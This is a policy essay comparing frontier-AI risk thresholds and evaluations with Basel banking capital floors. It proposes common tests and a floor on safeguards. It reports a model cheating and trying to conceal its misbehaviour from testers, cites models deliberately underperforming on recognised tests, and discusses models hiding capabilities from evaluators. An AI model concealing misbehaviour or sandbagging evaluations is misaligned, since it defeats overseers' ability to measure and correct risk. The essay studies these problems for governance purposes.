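An evaluator can be more certain about whether a model crosses a risk threshold than about the model's scores. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon differed by a factor of at least 24, but METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

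OpenAI had supplied those other scores, so the outside judgement rested partly on the developer's own measurements. The floor for correlation trading had the same weakness, because it used the banks' own estimates of default and loss. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post before publication. METR says OpenAI's review covered only confidential information and changed none of METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

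Evaluators can also draw opposite conclusions from the same behaviour. Sol cheated, and OpenAI told METR of incidents in which the model tried to conceal its misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI detected and shared these incidents, because the company would probably notice more serious problems too. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Another evaluator could reasonably treat the incidents mainly as a warning about the model, and changing how the tests are scored would not settle that disagreement.

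METR made one judgement about one threshold, and it was an easy judgement if the model was well below that threshold. Evaluators are likely to disagree more about a model close to the threshold, where the choice between 11 and 270 hours could determine whether they judge the model to be over it.

### Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

The probability of catastrophe depends on what a model can do, who would use it, what they would attempt, whether safeguards would stop them and how much damage would follow. A capability score covers only the first of these, so it cannot supply that probability, and METR's post does not give one.

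Suppose two teams agree completely on what a model can do, and each estimates the chance that it contributes to a major attack within a year.

| Step | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A capable group tries to use the model | 10% | 20% |
| The safeguards fail to stop it | 20% | 40% |
| The attack succeeds, given the model's help | 5% | 15% |
| All three | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The two teams differ by at most a factor of three on any single estimate, but their results differ by a factor of 12. Under a 0.5% cap on annual risk, one team would approve the model and the other would reject it.

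Real forecasts of the risk from AI as a whole differ by almost as much. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The participants discussed their reasons in teams over several months, but the two groups' estimates remained far apart.

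The tournament is weaker evidence than having the forecasters all assess the same model would be. Each forecaster had to imagine how AI would develop over the rest of the century, so part of the gap reflects different expectations about future technology. But the forecasters were not assessing their own products against a limit, so a wish to stay within one cannot explain the gap.

Experience is also unlikely to narrow the gap between estimates soon. A bank that lends to governments may wait decades for enough defaults to check its estimates. Extinction risk has to be estimated without any past cases, and if a catastrophe showed that the higher estimate was right, it would be too late to correct the lower one.

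## What a common test and a floor would need in frontier AI

Suppose several governments agree that no AI system may have more than a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and that each party will estimate that chance for itself. Party A and Party B assess the same new system and agree on all the figures in this table. The figures are invented and give the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people.

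| AI available to attackers | Chance of the attack in a year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.010% |
| Competitors' systems only | 0.045% |
| Competitors' systems and the new one | 0.050% |

Party A reports the total risk, which is 0.05%. Party B reports only the risk the new system adds to that from competitors' systems, which is 0.005%. Both comply with the ceiling, and neither has reported anything false. A dishonest party that privately estimated the total at 0.5% could also report 0.05%, and its report would look the same as Party A's.

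The two parties differ only in their baseline, the level of risk they compare the system with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that it is often unclear which baseline is right, including whether it should count competitors' systems. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists other possible baselines, such as the state of the world at an earlier date or the company's own previous model.

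Party B's method lets the total keep rising. Each developer may add 0.1 percentage points to a baseline that includes earlier releases, so after ten such releases the total is about 1%, ten times the ceiling, even though every developer has complied. Koessler and colleagues worry about this kind of reasoning, in which each company is reckless partly because it expects its competitors to be. Under Party A's method, however, Party A cannot release even a harmless system once competitors push the total above 0.1%. An agreement would have to fix the baseline and probably set a separate limit on the total.

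It would also have to specify which harms count. If the ceiling applied separately to cyberattacks, biological attacks and loss of control over AI, a system could pose a combined risk of about 0.3% and still comply. If the ceiling covered only harm within 12 months of release, it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

Many experts would expect AI as a whole to exceed a ceiling of 0.1%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, put the chance of catastrophic harm over the next five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk, if current trends continue. A constant risk of 10% over five years is about 2% a year. However, these estimates cover all AI systems together, and the survey also counted financial losses above $100 billion as catastrophic.

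### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

Koessler and colleagues consider a limit on risk the best rule in principle, but they do not recommend relying on a ceiling of this kind yet because they think risk estimates are too unreliable to decide whether a company may release a model. They recommend that companies first define how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to decide which capabilities require extra safeguards, and base most decisions on tests of those capabilities.

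Other industries set numerical limits. Under US aviation rules, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. Governments could not simply copy one of these limits for AI, because they vary widely by industry and country. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly probability ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The invented ceiling of 0.1% is 1,000 times as high as the most lenient of these limits.

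Koessler and colleagues also foresee that a company that must stay below a limit will have a reason to produce a low estimate, as banks do. They suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use several outside assessors. Each assessor could judge one step of a biological attack, such as acquiring the material or releasing it, which would make it harder for any one of them to steer the final figure.

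*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) outlines a system in which developers model the risk, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits. This closely resembles the IRB approach, so it could produce the same kind of variation unless the auditors agree on method. They are unlikely to agree soon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, notes that the EU's Code of Practice asks developers for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that the field has no consensus on what qualifies. Two developers could therefore use very different methods and both claim to follow the Code.

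### A proposal based on the Basel floor

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies the Basel rules to AI most directly. He proposes a score for how much damage a misaligned model could do, which he compares to RWA:

Effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model. Autonomy and reach are numbers between 0 and 1. Autonomy measures how freely the model can act, relative to the most autonomous systems so far. Reach measures how many people and systems it can affect, relative to the most widely used systems so far. A model with a higher score would need stronger safeguards and more testing.

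Mehta expects developers to choose favourable values, as he says banks do when they calculate RWA. He proposes standard tables for assigning the values, publication of the developer's score next to the standard one, and outside audits with penalties for misreporting. If a developer sets autonomy at 0.4 and reach at 0.25, while the standard table gives 0.8 and 0.5, the developer's score is 10% of training compute and the standard score is 40%. Publishing both would reveal the gap, and a floor at 72.5% of the standard score, the percentage Basel uses, would raise the developer's score to 29%.

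He calls the parallel with banks exact, but that overstates the bank evidence, because much of the variation between banks has causes other than dishonesty. His remedies do not depend on motive, though, since a standard table narrows the gap whether the developer was optimistic or dishonest.

A more serious weakness is that the score is relative. If a competitor releases a system twice as autonomous as any before it, a model that scored 0.8 for autonomy falls to 0.4 without having changed. Mehta wants the scale to move with the industry because he aims to watch for risks building up across developers. A moving scale would be unsuitable for setting a fixed ceiling on risk.

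### How a common test could work

Before relying on developers' estimates, governments could test how much the estimates depend on who makes them. The design here is an extrapolation from the Basel Committee's exercises, though AI researchers have already proposed some of its parts.

The organisers would choose one model, fix its version, safeguards and tools, and write one harm scenario specifying the damage, the period and the baseline. The model's developer, rival developers, government institutes and independent evaluators would then each estimate the scenario's probability. In the first round, they would all use the same test results, so any differences would come from judgement. In the second, they would also run their own tests, which would show how much choices such as the test harness add to the spread of estimates.

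Each estimator would record its inputs, its method of combining them and its safety margin separately. The next table, again with invented numbers, shows why.

| | Developer | Government institute | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A capable group attempts the attack | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| The safeguards fail | 10% | 20% | 10% |
| The attack succeeds | 5% | 10% | 5% |
| All three | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
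| Safety margin | None | None | Multiply by 4 |
| Reported risk | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The evaluator agrees with the developer about the system and has only added a larger margin for caution, so a common rule on margins would remove the difference between them. The institute disagrees with the developer about the system itself, and only better evidence could settle that dispute. A reader who saw only the last row would miss this, because there the institute and the evaluator seem to agree and the developer looks too optimistic.

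The organisers could also replace one input at a time with a common value, as the Basel Committee did with PD and LGD. If the institute used the developer's 5% for the chance that the attack succeeds, its result would fall from 0.2% to 0.1%.

Identical inputs can produce different estimates, depending on how they are combined. Multiplying the averages assumes that the steps are unrelated, but a skilled group is more likely both to get past the safeguards and to carry out the attack. Suppose half of the groups that might attempt an attack are skilled, with a 40% chance of defeating the safeguards and then a 20% chance of success, while the other half always fail at both steps. The averages are 20% and 10%, the same as the institute's. Multiplying them by the 10% chance of an attempt gives 0.2%, but the correct answer is 0.4%. Touzet and colleagues observe that published work on measuring AI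 risk tends to overlook such links. Using separate assessors for each step makes an estimate harder to manipulate, but the assessors are then more likely to miss these links.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) offers a procedure for collecting the inputs. Experts give their own best guesses and confidence intervals, then discuss them, revise them and combine the results. Whoever runs a common test should publish the individual estimates from before and after the discussion, because a combined figure would hide the disagreement that the test is meant to measure.

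Two additions to the test would help show whether developers' estimates are self-serving. Developers could submit the estimates they used when deciding whether to release a model, just as banks submitted the PDs they used to calculate RWA. They could also assess each other's models. If every developer rated its own model safer than its rivals rated it, that would suggest bias, although developers may also know their own models better. Companies would be reluctant to give rivals access, so the organisers might have to start with open models or host the tests themselves.

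### A floor on safeguards

A common test would show how far estimates differ but would not limit the consequences. The Basel floor does this with a percentage of a standardised figure. AI has no accepted standardised probability of catastrophe from which to take 72.5%, so a floor would work better if it applied to safeguards:

Required safeguards = the stricter of those based on the developer's estimate and those based on public triggers

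A trigger is a property that outsiders can check, such as how much compute the developer used. Level 1 might require basic security, while level 4 might require isolation from the internet and independent testing before each release.

| | Level from developer's estimate | Level from triggers | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| System 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| System 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

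The developer of System 1 gains nothing from its low estimate. The developer of System 3 has found a danger that the triggers miss, and its own estimate raises its requirement above the floor. It could still save money by lowering that estimate, so developers above the floor keep an incentive to report less risk, as banks above the Basel floor do.

This floor is stricter than Basel's, which lets a bank use its own models to reduce RWA to as much as 27.5% below the standardised figure. Governments could similarly let a developer go one level below the triggers if its estimate supported that. This would reward good measurement, but it would also restore some of the incentive to produce a low estimate. Because estimates are so uncertain now, there is a good case for allowing no reduction.

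Under such a floor, Party A and Party B would still report 0.05% and 0.005%, but both would need the same minimum safeguards. The triggers must not use the developer's own risk estimates, or the floor would fail as the 2013 floor for correlation trading did.

### Triggers that are hard to avoid

The table compares four possible triggers.

| Trigger | How outsiders could check it | How a developer could avoid it |
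|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Data-centre and chip records | Stop just below the threshold and improve the model in other ways |
| Capabilities measured by outsiders | Tests by evaluators with full access | Hide capabilities, or withhold the tools that reveal them |
| Developer's total spending on research or compute | Audited accounts | Divide the work between companies |
| Number of users and connected systems | Contracts and usage records | Keep the model for internal use |

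Compute is the easiest to measure, and before training starts a developer knows roughly how much it will use. The EU AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risk. But compute is a poor guide to what a model can do with better software around it, such as the harness that raised GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use compute only as a first filter to decide which models need closer examination. Wills gives it a similar role in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which proposes a law barring developers from training above a compute threshold unless they submit to supervision.

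Measured capabilities are closer to the risk itself, but the result depends on the evaluator's skill and the developer's cooperation. The model's own behaviour may also distort the result. Mehta cites experiments in which frontier models deliberately did worse on tests they recognised. Evaluators would need to choose their own tests and tools, and have enough access to check whether a low score was genuine.

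A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, suggests regulating developers based on, for example, their yearly spending on AI research or compute. This would cover risks that do not come from a particular model, such as an employee sabotaging safety systems. It would also stop a company from avoiding the rules by training several models just below a compute threshold. But a company that spends little because it builds on someone else's model could still avoid the rules.

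These weaknesses matter less if any one of the triggers is enough on its own. To avoid all four, a developer would have to use little compute, do poorly on outside tests, spend little and have few users. Few companies could do that and stay at the frontier. The main gap would be a small developer that secretly improves a copied or stolen model.

Mehta argues that thresholds should move, because developers can plan releases around fixed ones. He would tighten requirements when capabilities are advancing quickly and relax them in calmer periods, partly so that the rules survive changes of government. For a floor, tightening is sensible but relaxing is not, because a dangerous model does not become safer when progress slows.

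### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

AI has no equivalent of a bank's default records. Koessler and colleagues note that there is little data from past incidents, so estimates depend mostly on models and expert judgement. This makes AI less comparable to mortgages, but it is still comparable to loans to borrowers that rarely default. The case for a floor is even stronger for AI than for those loans, because developers have less evidence to support a low estimate. Data on near misses and smaller incidents could improve some inputs to the estimates, but would be less useful for estimating the most extreme outcomes.

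Frontier AI has no accepted standardised method, which is a more serious problem for the comparison. Basel's floor was based on risk weights that the Committee had revised over decades. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aerospace can specify in advance how a system might fail, but that this is not possible for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. Mehta adds that auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, whereas an AI developer has no such accounts of its capabilities. These difficulties are a reason to set a floor on safeguards instead of on estimated probabilities. They also mean that governments would have to negotiate the level of safeguards with little evidence about how much each level lowers the risk.

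Few supervisors have the access that the European Central Bank had when it inspected 65 banks. Several proposals aim to change this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends giving private auditors secure access to companies' non-public information. According to an opinion article in Fortune (2026), a US bill called the FRONTIER Act would license independent organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risk within acceptable bounds. Thomas (2026) proposes an industry body under federal supervision, modelled on the one that regulates US brokers, and reports that Google has backed a similar structure.

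These proposals mainly settle who checks the developer and leave open how to measure the risk. If licensed auditors used different methods, a developer could choose the auditor likely to give the lowest estimate, so a common test should include the auditors. Wills also warns that supervisors may defer too much to companies, particularly those that can offer them much higher salaries. The shortage of independent supervisors strengthens the case for a floor, because checking compute or spending requires less access than checking a full risk model. However, checking the capability trigger requires almost as much access as an inspection.

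*Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) contrasts the short, stable scorecards that banks traditionally used with AI models that change continuously. The European Central Bank's investigations took about 30 weeks on average, and in that time a developer might replace the model under review. A floor that applies automatically would avoid this wait, but its triggers would also become outdated quickly. Governments would need a way to update them within months, which would be hard if every change required a new international agreement. The Basel floor was agreed in 2017 and will not apply in full in the EU until 2030.

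The largest difference between banking and frontier AI is that capital cannot absorb an AI catastrophe. If a bank underestimates its losses, its capital may still cover them, and if it doesn't, a central bank or government can step in. Mehta acknowledges that AI has no equivalent rescue. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) suggests that regulators could require developers to invest in safety research in proportion to risk, much as banks hold capital. That research might prevent a disaster but, unlike capital, would not cover the losses from one. Penalties after the event would also do little to encourage honest estimates because, as Colliard says of extreme bank losses, it is too late to collect by the time anyone discovers the error. The case for minimum safeguards before release is therefore strong, even though the comparison with banking is weak here.

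Unlike a loan, an AI model could also behave differently when it is being tested. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) criticises AI companies for falling short of risk assessment in mature fields, where the system being assessed cannot subvert the assessment. If a model hid a capability from every evaluator, a common test would lead them all to the same wrong answer. This is a reason to keep at least one trigger, such as compute, that does not depend on how the model behaves.

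Mehta anticipates the objection that, given these differences, the ratios and tiers would look rigorous but give false assurance. He replies that he is borrowing the function of the Basel rules and would test and correct his measures in trial exercises before relying on them. That answer is reasonable for a voluntary trial, but it would not justify a binding ceiling based on untested measures.

### Whether a crude floor would misdirect effort

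A floor could push developers to adopt the safeguards it lists instead of the ones their systems most need. It could also burden a large, harmless model while missing a small, dangerous one. In banking, according to GlobalCapital, regulators once abandoned a leverage ratio because it encouraged riskier lending, although they brought one back after the financial crisis. Wills adds that rigid rules for AI are likely to go out of date quickly.

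How much this matters depends on how many developers badly underestimate their risk. The next table gives invented yearly risks for two kinds of developer.

| | No floor | With a floor |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with an accurate estimate | 0.04% | 0.06% |
| Developer with a far too low estimate | 0.8% | 0.4% |

The floor makes the accurate developer's system slightly more dangerous, because it diverts money from better safeguards. It halves the risk from the other developer, which would otherwise have done very little. With these numbers, the floor lowers average risk if more than about one developer in 21 is like the other developer. But if the required safeguards were chosen so badly that they cut that developer's risk only from 0.8% to 0.78%, the floor would lower average risk only if more than half of all developers were like it.

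Defenders of a floor can reply that it could mostly require secure storage of the model, independent testing and incident reporting, which help against many kinds of risk, rather than detailed technical measures. An independent body could also approve a different safeguard if the developer shows, with evidence beyond its own risk estimate, that the safeguard works at least as well. Because the stricter requirement applies, developers would still have to deal with dangers that the triggers miss. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they examined, including finance and nuclear power, combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with estimates of probability.

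The objection therefore applies most strongly to a long list of specific safeguards and least to a rule that requires outside examination of powerful models. Such a rule would still cost money and delay some harmless systems. Mehta, who also worries that heavy compliance costs could entrench the largest companies, would set requirements in proportion to a developer's capabilities and reach.
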